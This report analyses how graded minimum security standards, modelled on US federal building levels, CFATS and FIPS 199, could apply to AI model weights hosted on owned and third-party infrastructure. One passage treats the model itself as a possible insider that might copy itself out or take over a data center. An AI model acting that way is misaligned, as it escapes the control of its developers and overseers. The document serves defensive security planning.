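# Graded minimum security standards for AI systems on owned and third-party infrastructure

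## What is being protected, and who runs the machines

A graded minimum standard sorts sites or systems into levels and sets the minimum protection for each. Governments use such standards for office buildings and computer systems. The same approach can apply to AI, with operators required to provide stronger protection for models that could do more harm. Applying it to AI is not simple, because the company that develops a model often owns neither the building nor the machines it runs on, and sometimes does not know who its users are.

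### The model as a file

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that a program adjusts during training, a little at a time, until the model predicts its training text well and, in later rounds, behaves the way its developer wants. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model theft, describes the weights as "massive matrices" stored mostly in specialized data centers, though some researchers still had copies on their laptops at that time. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

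Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and some of them fail along the way. The training program therefore regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that the run can resume from the last one after a crash. Checkpoints accumulate, and they are worth stealing. A checkpoint saved before the final rounds of training may have much of the finished model's ability but little of its training to refuse harmful requests.

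Inference is the process of running a user's request through the finished model's weights to produce an answer. The chips that do this must together hold a complete working copy of the weights. A developer that serves one model from ten data centers therefore has at least ten copies to guard, and a thief needs only one. A copy can fit on a portable drive. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes.

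### Theft, sabotage and misuse

Theft means that someone copies the weights. The developer loses expensive property, but Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on protecting weights against nation states, thinks it is far worse that the thief can remove the safety training and that the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. She adds that the methods behind a model are even harder to guard than the weights, since a valuable trick may be a couple of lines of code.

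A saboteur damages the model rather than stealing it, by tampering with the training data or the model itself. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow steeply as AI systems take over much of AI research, when one successful attack might put a developer permanently behind. She adds that even covert sabotage that works gradually at first could use up resources and set the developer back substantially. Old checkpoints help, provided the developer can tell which ones predate the tampering.

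An attacker can misuse a model without breaking in, by opening an account and asking it for help. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples of misuse in its 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The company tries to prevent misuse with guardrails on the model and "trusted access programs". Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. That figure is a poor measure of danger because it probably includes rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, which is closer to slow, partial theft using ordinary access than to a bioweapons plot.

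Thiergart also wants defenders to treat the model itself as a possible insider that might copy itself out or try to take over the data center. When deciding what to protect, defenders can still count these acts as theft or sabotage, even though the model commits them.

These harms call for different defenses. A paying customer with bad intentions can use the system remotely, so a fence doesn't stop them, and a technician who tampers with the hardware never has to pass the identity check at sign-up. It therefore matters a great deal which company controls physical access and which controls customer sign-up.

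### Four hosting arrangements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on the subject in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment of an AI data center into four zones: computing, data storage, outside access, and management. Administrators use the management zone to configure the machines, set up storage and networks, handle identities, and run audits and monitoring. The management plane is the separate set of controllers and software that operators use to start, update and configure servers. Anyone with full control of it can reach many machines without physical access to any of them. The NIST draft leaves the building, the perimeter and the staff to a companion effort, but a security standard for whole sites has to include them too.

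A developer can place its model in four main ways. It can build and run its own data center campus. It can lease a hall in a colocation building, where a landlord supplies space, power, cooling and guards, and the tenants bring their own machines. It can rent servers from a cloud company and install its software on them. Or it can let a cloud company resell access to the model, run the service and bill the customers. In all but the first, another company is the host, meaning it owns or operates infrastructure on which the model runs.

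| Arrangement | Building | Hardware | Management plane | Software that runs the model | User accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned campus | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Leased colocation hall | Landlord | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Rented cloud servers | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Developer, on top of the cloud company's system software | Developer |
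| Resale by a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, with a model from the developer | Cloud company |

The table shows the typical pattern, and a contract can change any single cell. Contracts also divide security duties between host and tenant, though not always in the same way. The columns matter more than the names of the arrangements. When a developer moves from a colocation hall to rented servers, control of the management plane passes to the cloud company. A landlord's employee who wants the weights has to get through a locked door and tamper with a machine, whereas a cloud company's administrator may be able to act remotely. With resale, control of the accounts also passes to the reseller, and the developer may no longer see who is using its model or what they are asking it to do.

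### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Infrastructure that a developer does not own and operate itself is third-party infrastructure, and two of the largest developers depend on it heavily.

The November version of Anthropic's prospectus lists $895.4 billion in signed contracts and leases, almost all for data centers and chips, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Google is to receive at least $121.3 billion of this, Amazon $110 billion, Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, and SpaceX's AI unit up to $120.5 billion. Two smaller infrastructure companies, Nscale and Lambda, together account for about $86 billion. OpenAI has promised its cloud partners more than $730 billion, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), including about $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for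 Amazon, and about $20 billion each for CoreWeave and Cerebras.

Those sums overstate what is running today. They cover many years, many of OpenAI's are upper limits, and about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. They are better evidence of how many companies run these developers' models or will soon.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, and that at least two thirds went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool for all of these uses, and the pool comes largely from outside suppliers, so their machines very likely hold checkpoints and unreleased models as well as public ones. A standard that covered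 third-party sites only where they serve customers would miss those checkpoints and unreleased models.

Resale is also common. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their clouds, as The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* notes. All three also develop competing models. Anthropic told investors that these companies are its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. SpaceX also has its own AI unit, and it owns the Nvidia chips it rents to Anthropic, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports.

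Real sites don't fit the table's categories as neatly. According to The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre*, Crusoe owns the data center at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle leases it and fills it with servers, and OpenAI trains and deploys its models on them. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* reports that OpenAI trained its Astra model there. If so, checkpoints from one of the most advanced training runs to date probably sat on Oracle's servers in Crusoe's building.

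Anthropic's five sites with the infrastructure company Fluidstack have even more owners. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the contracts. Separate project companies build and own the data centers. Fluidstack rents the completed capacity and subleases it to Anthropic. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, it also supplies deployment and operating services. Another company, set up for this deal, buys the racks of TPUs (Google's AI chips) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Lenders care about that clause for financial reasons, but it also matters for security because somebody must make sure that no weights remain on a machine that changes hands.

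A developer may not know who owns all the hardware it uses. Microsoft rents some of its AI chip capacity from third parties, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), so a developer that signs with Microsoft could end up on hardware owned by a company with which it has no contract.

AI developers probably won't move to campuses of their own soon. Anthropic says it is moving from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and directly leased chips, but it won't own the sites developed through its partnership with the asset manager Macquarie (2026) and the Singaporean investor GIC. The two investors will own the platform that develops and operates them, and Anthropic will be the anchor tenant. OpenAI had hoped to build its own first data center in Milam County, Texas, but could not borrow on good enough terms. It settled for control over the design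 of the computing clusters, racks, cooling and power, while SoftBank's side builds and owns the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. Other companies can borrow more cheaply, which pushes developers to lease space regardless of what their security teams prefer.

The contracts are also hard to leave. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel only if the host commits a serious breach and fails to repair it. Poor security at a host would let Anthropic cancel only if the contract counts it as such a breach. A developer that wants its hosts to meet a minimum security standard therefore has to get that standard into the contract before signing.

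### A floor or a case-by-case judgment

A developer that wants to know how much protection one of these sites needs could commission a risk assessment. The assessor estimates who might attack that site, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm would follow, then recommends protections to match. The drafters of a minimum standard instead decide once, in advance, what protections every site in a class must have. Anyone checking a site then only has to determine which class it belongs to and whether it has those protections.

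A risk assessment might recommend different protections for two identical data halls if one is in a quiet town and the other is across the street from a foreign consulate. A minimum standard sets the same baseline requirements for both if they fall into the same class, although the operator near the consulate is free to add to them.

An assessment fits the site better than a floor, at least when the assessor is good and honest. But an outsider has trouble telling whether an assessment was careful or merely convenient, and a developer that already owes its host a hundred billion dollars has reason to find the site acceptable. A floor is cruder but easier to check. It also lets a landlord know what to build before any tenant has signed, which matters when a site passes through four or five companies. Its weaknesses are that attackers improve while the text stays the same, and that companies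 may do only the minimum. A graded standard combines the two methods by using a rough judgment of risk to assign the site to a level, then applying the fixed floor for that level.

### A constructed example

The following case is invented. A developer has one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and has not published the weights. In the developer's tests, the model found and exploited flaws in ordinary corporate networks with little human help. Tests of whether it could help with biological weapons were inconclusive. The same weights are at three sites.

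- **Site A** is a campus that the developer owns. It trained the model there and keeps all the checkpoints there. Its own employees guard the gate, run the management plane and operate the servers.
- **Site B** is a hall in a colocation building that the developer shares with three other tenants. The landlord runs the doors, the power and the cooling. The developer owns the racks, manages them remotely, and uses them to serve its own customers. No checkpoints are stored at this site, only the finished weights.
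- **Site C** is a resale service. A cloud company runs the model on its own servers in its own building and sells access to its own customers. The developer delivered the weights and receives a share of the revenue. Its staff cannot log in to the servers, and it does not see the customers' names.

Someone who wants to steal the finished weights can target whichever of the three sites is least protected. Someone who only wants to misuse the model can apply to the developer for an account and, if refused, apply to the cloud company.

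## How a graded minimum standard is set

Assigning levels to Sites A, B and C requires a rule for grading them. The US government has graded its civilian buildings by such a rule since 1995. Its method is mostly public and shows where numbers are useful and where judgment is still needed.

### The Oklahoma City bombing and the first five levels

On April 19, 1995, a truck bomb destroyed the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. At the time, the federal government had no formal security standards for the buildings it owned or leased, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Interagency Security Committee and Security Standards for Federal Buildings* (2007). President Clinton ordered a review the next day. One group of security specialists drew up minimum standards while another inspected more than 1,200 federal sites, and both groups published their findings that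 June.

The first version of the standard sorted buildings into five levels, mostly by size and headcount. A Level I building had at most 2,500 square feet, ten or fewer federal employees and few visitors. A Level IV building had more than 150,000 square feet and more than 450 employees. Level V buildings, such as the Pentagon, were about as large as those in Level IV but were ranked higher because their missions were critical to national security.

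In October 1995, Executive Order 12977 created a permanent body, the Interagency Security Committee, to look after the security of federal buildings. Executive Order 14111 replaced that order in 2023, and the committee now has 66 member departments and agencies. It published the current standard, *The Risk Management Process* (2024), in July 2024. The standard covers buildings that civilian federal staff or contractors regularly occupy, including leased ones.

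### Scoring a building

The grade is called the facility security level, or FSL. An assessor determines it by giving the building one to four points on each of five equally weighted factors. The table gives a shortened version of the committee's criteria.

| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission criticality | Local administration | District or statewide services | General criminal investigation, regional management | National leadership, intelligence, nuclear missions |
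| Symbolism | Nothing marks it as federal | Federal signs or seals | Well-known regional federal building | White House, federal courthouses |
| Population | Under 100 | 101 to 250 | 251 to 750 | Over 750, or any childcare center |
| Size (square feet) | Up to 10,000 | Up to 100,000 | Up to 250,000 | Over 250,000 |
| Threat to tenants | Little public contact, very low crime | Mostly friendly contact, low crime | Occasionally hostile contact, moderate crime | Hostile contact, high crime, or over ten incidents a year |

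A total of 5 to 7 points puts the building at Level I, 8 to 12 at Level II, 13 to 17 at Level III, and 18 to 20 at Level IV.

A hypothetical building of 80,000 square feet has a federal seal over the door and houses a benefits office serving the district and a team of fraud investigators. About 300 people, including visitors, are inside at a time. The benefits office would score 2 points for mission and the investigators 3. The committee uses the highest score of any federal tenant, so the building gets 3. It gets 2 for symbolism, 3 for population and 2 for size. It also gets 3 for threat, the score the committee gives general law enforcement. The total is 13, the lowest score for Level III. If the investigators moved out and benefits staff took their desks, mission and threat would each drop to 2, and the building would be at Level II with 11 points.

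The assessor and the tenants can then move the result up or down one level for circumstances that the table does not cover. A short stay might justify a lower grade, and damage that would spread to other infrastructure might justify a higher one. The committee forbids raising the grade because of one particular threat, which belongs in the later risk assessment, or lowering it just to save money. The invented building has no such circumstances and stays at Level III.

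The tenants make the final decision on the grade. They are expected to pay for the protections if they can, so they have a reason to prefer a low grade. As a check, a separate security organization does the preliminary scoring, and disputes can go to senior officials of the agencies involved.

Adding the points can rate small but dangerous sites too low. A laboratory with 4 points for mission and 1 for each other factor totals 8, which is Level II. The committee anticipated this problem and uses a laboratory as its own example. Its remedy is Level V, which no point total reaches but an agency can assign by judgment. The committee suggests doing so when a building scores high on mission or symbolism and is one of a kind, or nearly so.

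That remedy would not help much with AI. Suppose an assessor scored the leased hall at Site B as if it were a federal building. The committee gives 4 points for mission to a site holding information that could cause significant loss of life if compromised, and the model might be that dangerous. But the hall has few staff, no sign outside and little contact with the public. With 50,000 square feet in a quiet area, it would total 9 points, or Level II. It isn't one of a kind either, because Sites A and C hold the same weights. Rarity is a sensible test for the risk that an attacker destroys something irreplaceable, but extra copies increase the risk of theft.

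### From baseline to accepted risk

Each FSL has a matching baseline level of protection: Minimum for Level I, Low for Level II, Medium for Level III, High for Level IV and Very High for Level V. Planners use this baseline when they design a new building or advertise for a lease before anyone has assessed the site.

The baseline lasted longer in the previous edition, *The Risk Management Process* (2021), which recommended it as a set of protections for agencies to adapt to local conditions. In the 2024 edition, it applies only until the security organization completes a risk assessment. The assessor rates the risk of each "undesirable event", such as theft or robbery, and the necessary protection for each event has to match that rating. The building keeps its FSL, which now mainly determines how often the assessment is repeated, which is every five years at Levels I and II and every three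 years at higher levels.

Here is how it might go at the invented building, which opened with Medium protection against everything.

| Event | Protection in place | Assessed risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Medium | High | Add protection |
| Robbery | Medium | Minimum | Consider reducing protection |
| Poisoning of the air supply | Medium | High | Keep Medium and formally accept the remaining risk |

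The standard uses the air supply as an example. High protection may require air intakes on the roof, and moving them in an existing building can be too expensive or physically impossible. The tenants then consider the next level down, where cameras and guard patrols watch the intakes at ground level. If they can do that, they do it, write down why they could not do more, and accept the difference in protection. Otherwise, they repeat the process at the next lower level.

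The committee gives the security organization 45 days after its initial report to deliver a final one with costs, and gives the tenants 90 days to answer it, with no extension. If an agency refuses to pay, it is treated as accepting the risk, and its headquarters must record that. The committee also suggests that headquarters itself approve any case where a building needs High or Very High protection and can't get it.

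No site's protection may fall below Minimum, the set of measures for Level I buildings. This floor is much lower than the five grades suggest. A Level IV courthouse that needs High protection could operate with much less, provided the responsible people had worked down the levels properly and documented their reasons. The standard therefore grades the starting point and the paperwork more firmly than the floor. A strict graded minimum, with a floor for each level, would have to forbid some of these decisions to accept less protection. It would also have to specify what happens to a site that cannot comply, and closing a federal courthouse is an unattractive option. The committee tells tenants to consider moving but recognizes that many can't.

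### The design-basis threat

An assessor who rates the risk of theft as High bases much of that rating on the committee's Design-Basis Threat Report, which describes the kinds of attackers that federal buildings face, how they are organized and what they can do. A design-basis threat is the set of attacks that a site must be built to withstand. For example, engineers who design a wall against a truck bomb need to know how big the bomb is, and they accept that a bigger one may bring the wall down.

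Every assessment must consider all the events in the report. An assessor can depart from the report's threat ratings but must justify doing so. This helps small agencies that have no current intelligence of their own. It also makes two assessors more likely to reach the same answer about the same building, a consistency the committee requires of any method.

The public cannot read the report. *Interagency Security Committee Policies, Standards, Best Practices, Guidance Documents, and White Papers*, a catalog kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that chairs the committee, lists it as "For Official Use Only" and available only to people with a need to know. This is presumably because a published list of the attacks that buildings can withstand would also show attackers which ones might succeed.

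The same restriction applies to the appendix that lists the protections for each level. An outsider can use the public table to work out that a building is at Level III, but can't look up what Level III requires or judge whether it would stop a competent attacker. This secrecy would be awkward for AI, where a developer, a landlord and a cloud company may all need to read the requirements before they sign a contract. A compromise would be to publish the class of attacker that each level should stop and restrict only the detailed scenarios.

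### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

The committee treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and lets each agency choose the mathematics. Several important US methods simply multiply them:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The product of threat, vulnerability and consequence equals the average loss per year if threat is the probability that somebody attempts an attack that year, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. This assumes at most one attempt per year and no loss from a failed one.

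In a hypothetical example, attackers mostly ignore a depot that they could easily enter, and they often target a courthouse but rarely get into it. A successful attack on either would cost 100 million dollars.

- Depot: 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5
- Courthouse: 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5

The depot's score could rise further than the courthouse's, although the two look equally risky now. The depot's low threat score may only mean that attackers have not yet noticed how weak it is. If they notice, and its threat rises to 0.5, its score becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 without any change to the building. Even a certain attack would only bring the courthouse's score to 10.

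Following the formula can also lead a manager to spend money on the wrong building. Suppose a manager can afford to cut vulnerability by 0.1 at either the courthouse or the depot. This would lower the courthouse's score from 5 to 0 but the depot's only from 5 to 4, so a manager who trusts the scores spends the money on the courthouse. If an informed attacker then makes one attempt at whichever building is easier to attack, he chooses the depot, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 100, or 50 million dollars. The expected loss would have been 40 million dollars if the manager had spent the money on the depot.

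Averaging threat and vulnerability separately also understates risk when the two rise together. Suppose a building is equally likely to have a serious flaw that attackers have found or to have no serious flaw. In the first case, threat and vulnerability are both 0.5 and the risk is 25. In the second, both are 0.1 and the risk is 1. The average risk is 13, but an assessor who averages each element first gets 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9.

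Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods that multiply these three factors can fail to direct resources to where they reduce risk most. He drew examples from a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) framework for critical infrastructure. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him as preferring two-step models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then chooses a defense accordingly. The manager who protects the depot does this on a very small scale.

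Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, extended the criticism to probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that engineers developed to analyze machine failures. Unlike machines, terrorists can gather information and research several options before they choose, and Brown and Cox called the use of these methods on them "unjustified in general".

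The risk analyst Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox quote this in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) and answer that he refuted none of their technical points. They add that attackers often know things defenders don't, so defenders can't produce valid probabilities for what those attackers will do. If the quotation is fair, Ezell was disputing who deserved credit more than whether the limitations exist.

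A better defense of the older methods is that the alternative also relies on guesses. Predicting an attacker's best response means assuming what he wants, what he knows and what resources he has. If those assumptions are wrong, the result will be precise but will describe a different attacker from the one the defender faces.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more favorable to the three elements. It said that defining risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence is a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk into parts. This is a weaker claim than defining risk as the product of the three, since it leaves open how they combine. The review also warned that pitfalls in risk analysis tools can sometimes invalidate the results, and urged the department to hire people who understand them.

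Another approach keeps the three elements but applies them to one specific attack at a time. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) proposes starting with a full set of plausible scenarios, then assessing consequence, then vulnerability, and finally how likely the threat is. This order lets an assessor consider how attractive the weaknesses already identified would be to an attacker, though it doesn't guarantee that the assessor will do so.

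Cox's objection applies fully to the theft of model weights. A thief can pick the weakest of Sites A, B and C, so the threat to Site B depends on how well the other two are protected, and an assessor who looks only at Site B cannot reliably quantify it. Threat, vulnerability and consequence still make a good checklist, but multiplying them is a poor way to rank sites when the attacker can choose among them.

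### Sums, products, matrices and high-water marks

Drafters can also combine ratings with a matrix or a high-water mark. A matrix is a grid, usually with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other, and each cell contains a level. A high-water mark gives a site the highest grade that any of its parts or objectives receives.

The next table applies all of these to three invented sites, with each element rated from 1 to 4. By design, its matrix assigns at least Level III to the worst consequences, however unlikely the attack, and never more than Level II to the mildest.

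| Site | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Sum | Product | Matrix | High-water mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen laboratory | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | Level III | 4 |
| Benefits office in a rough area | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 | Level II | 4 |
| Ordinary office | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Level II | 2 |

Adding the ratings ties the laboratory with the ordinary office, and multiplying them puts it last. Part of the problem is that the ratings are ranks, not quantities. On the federal scale, a building with 800 people gets 4 points for population and one with 80 gets 1, so ten times as many people earns only four times the points. The product of such ranks therefore doesn't measure an amount of anything.

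The matrix gives the laboratory the right level because its drafters chose that level. The main advantage of setting levels this way is that a critic can point to a cell and argue that its level is wrong, which is harder to do with a product. But the matrix's bands are coarse, so two nearly identical sites can fall into different bands, and it accounts for attackers who change targets no better than the product does.

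A high-water mark sets the grade by the highest rating, so several low ratings can't hide a high one. But it also gives the benefits office the same grade as the laboratory, which is absurd, and overprotecting many such offices is expensive. It works better within consequence alone, where it picks out the worst of several possible harms. The federal building standard uses it similarly, taking the highest tenant rating for each factor before adding the factors together. US rules for federal information systems, which start from the FIPS 199 categories, also use a high-water mark.

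Including vulnerability in the grade creates a circular problem under any of these rules. If weak protection raises a site's grade, then good protection lowers it, and a lower grade requires less protection. A site could install guards, drop a level and then no longer be required to keep them. The federal standard mostly avoids this problem. None of its five factors measures the locks, guards or barriers already in place. The assessor considers these only later, when comparing existing protection with what the site needs. A standard for AI could do the same by setting the grade from consequence and threat and using vulnerability to measure how far a site falls short of the required protection.

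### What happened at chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) tested these ideas outside government buildings. DHS started the program in 2007 to keep terrorists from attacking chemical plants or stealing from them. Companies that held more than a set amount of any of 322 chemicals had to report to DHS, which placed the high-risk sites in four tiers. A site could choose its own security measures as long as they met 18 performance standards to the degree its tier required.

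By January 2013 the department had reviewed about 40,000 sites and assigned 3,495 of them a final tier, including 117 in Tier 1, the tier for the most dangerous sites. It was supposed to base the tiers on threat, vulnerability and consequence. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) that the department based them mainly on one part of one of these three elements.

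| Element | What the tiers used in early 2013 |
|---|---|
| Consequence | Human casualties only; no economic losses |
| Threat | Nothing for about 90 percent of tiered sites; five-year-old data for the rest |
| Vulnerability | Nothing |

The 90 percent were sites where the main worry was theft. Officials said they could not predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical, so their model assumed an attack at an unspecified place that would cause the most harm. GAO was unconvinced, because the department's sabotage model also assumed an attack somewhere else and did include threat. Still, the officials' difficulty was real, and it is greater for stolen weights, because a thief can use them anywhere and the data center's location gives almost no indication of who will be hurt. For the remaining 10 percent of sites, the department estimated threat mostly from the metropolitan area, using scores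 that it updated every year for another program. The officials in charge of the tiers did not know that the scores they were using were out of date.

The department had asked companies many questions about vulnerability, including how easily an attacker could reach the site and how guards would respond. It did not use the answers for tiering, because nobody had verified them and companies tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses. It therefore treated every plant as equally vulnerable. GAO was right that this broke the program's own rule. But the approach was more reasonable than it sounds, because it kept companies from getting a lower tier by understating their weaknesses, and officials did not expect to change a plant's tier as its security improved. The main drawback was that the department could not set priorities within a tier, because it could not tell which of two Tier 1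 plants had weaker security.

The department's estimates of consequence, the element it did use, also had errors. In 2011 officials found wrong data in the model for chemical releases and lowered the tier of about 250 sites, about 100 of which then left the program. Later they discovered that the model had ignored population density for about 150 sites outside the continental United States. They expected few tiers to change as a result, but a missing input can evidently go unnoticed for years.

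DHS accepted the criticism. Outside experts reviewed its method in 2013 and made 44 recommendations, and the department spent the next three years rebuilding the method. Sandia National Laboratories helped develop a model of economic losses and then worked with the department to verify and validate the whole approach, finishing in January 2017. The department also revised how it scored threat and vulnerability. By August 2018, GAO considered its recommendations on tiering implemented. That is good evidence that the department repaired the method, but it doesn't show whether the new tiers predicted attacks any better, which would be hard to determine with so few attacks on chemical plants.

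Congress let the program's authority expire in July 2023. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which then ran the program, had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them, according to HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, an article written from inside the agency. After the lapse, CISA could no longer inspect the roughly 3,200 sites it considered high-risk or check new workers against the terrorist watchlist. Companies could ask for a voluntary assessment, but they no longer had to keep the cameras, fences and locks the program had made them install. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that the program was still lapsed three years later, largely because one senator objected to renewing it.

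## Consequence: grading by the harm a model could do

A consequence grade depends on how much harm a successful attack would do, not on who might attack or how strong the defenses are. US agencies have graded their information this way since 2004, and the largest AI developers do something similar when they decide how strictly to secure a model.

### The federal grades for information

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, covers three kinds of loss, and an agency grades each by the effect it could have. An organization loses confidentiality when somebody sees information without authorization, integrity when somebody changes or destroys it without authorization, and availability when the people who need it can't get or use it.

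| Grade | Size of the effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor financial loss, minor harm to people |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant financial loss, significant harm to people but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Major financial loss, deaths or life-threatening injuries |

Most systems hold several kinds of information, so for each kind of loss, FIPS 199 gives the system the highest grade that any of its information receives, called the high-water mark. One example is a system that controls the power supply of a large military base. Nobody would be harmed if an outsider read the sensor data, but false or missing readings could be disastrous. The system also holds routine office records, which are graded Low for all three kinds of loss. It therefore starts with Low for confidentiality and High for integrity and availability. The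 managers in the example then raise confidentiality to Moderate, because an intruder could learn how the system itself works. A companion standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of its three grades, which here is High.

Threat and vulnerability come in later, when the agency assesses risk, so a better lock doesn't lower a FIPS 199 grade.

### Grading a set of weights

FIPS 199 doesn't bind AI developers, but an assessor could apply it to Site B, the leased hall in the invented example, roughly as follows.

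| Information at Site B | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | High | High | Low |
| Customers' requests and the model's answers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Maintenance records | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | High | High | Moderate |

Theft of the weights would cause the developer a major financial loss, which is enough to rate them High for confidentiality. A saboteur who altered them could insert flaws into the code that the model writes for thousands of customers. The weights rate Low for availability because Sites A and C have copies.

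A model that could help somebody start a pandemic should be graded High under FIPS 199, but so should a hospital database if tampering with it could kill one patient. FIPS 199 has no higher grade, so it can't separate the models that need the most protection from thousands of ordinary systems.

The NIST scheme also handles harm to outsiders poorly. It bases the categories on the potential impact "on an organization", although the definitions also mention individuals and the assessor has to consider the national interest. A careful assessor could therefore count outsiders killed with a stolen model, but a less careful one might overlook them. For example, a small laboratory might train a biology model cheaply and lose little if somebody copied it. An assessor who looked mainly at the laboratory's operations and assets could rate that loss Moderate, even if the model would help the thief make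 a virus more contagious.

Misuse by customers doesn't fit the categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A customer who persuades the model to plan a cyberattack has authorized access, sees only answers sent to his own account, and changes nothing, so the developer loses none of the three.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers instead use consequence grading, which bases a model's protection on the harm people could do with it rather than on what the developer would lose. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for that ability and strengthens its protection if the model has it.

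Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and use it. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, could use it in place of a world-leading specialist (one of perhaps a few hundred) to design and deploy a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

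The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold separately from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Security recommended to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons | Keep at least its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
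| Automated research | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical AI development that AI systems check for problems | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

ASL-3 is a set of protections that Anthropic already uses, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and security controls for the weights. A 2024 plan in Anthropic's (2026) update history gives some idea of those controls. Employees would need approval and a hardware key to get temporary access to the weights, and fake weights would serve as traps for intruders. SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND, is much more demanding than ASL-3 and is meant to protect weights against state-level attackers.

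In the middle column, Anthropic promises about the same minimum security for a model that could help create a new pandemic as for one that could help a novice make a known weapon, although the first has a higher grade. The stronger requirement appears only in the right-hand column. Anthropic's fourth threshold covers models with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, but it mostly requires monitoring and evidence about the model's behavior.

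OpenAI uses two thresholds for each kind of danger. In the April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so its scale starts far above FIPS 199's High. Security controls for a High model had to meet the company's High standard. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models and said it would halt further development of such a model until it had written one.

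The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* tied its thresholds to RAND's scale. It called for security around SL2 for models that gave substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams. A host could use this version most easily, because each threshold maps to a security level defined outside the company.

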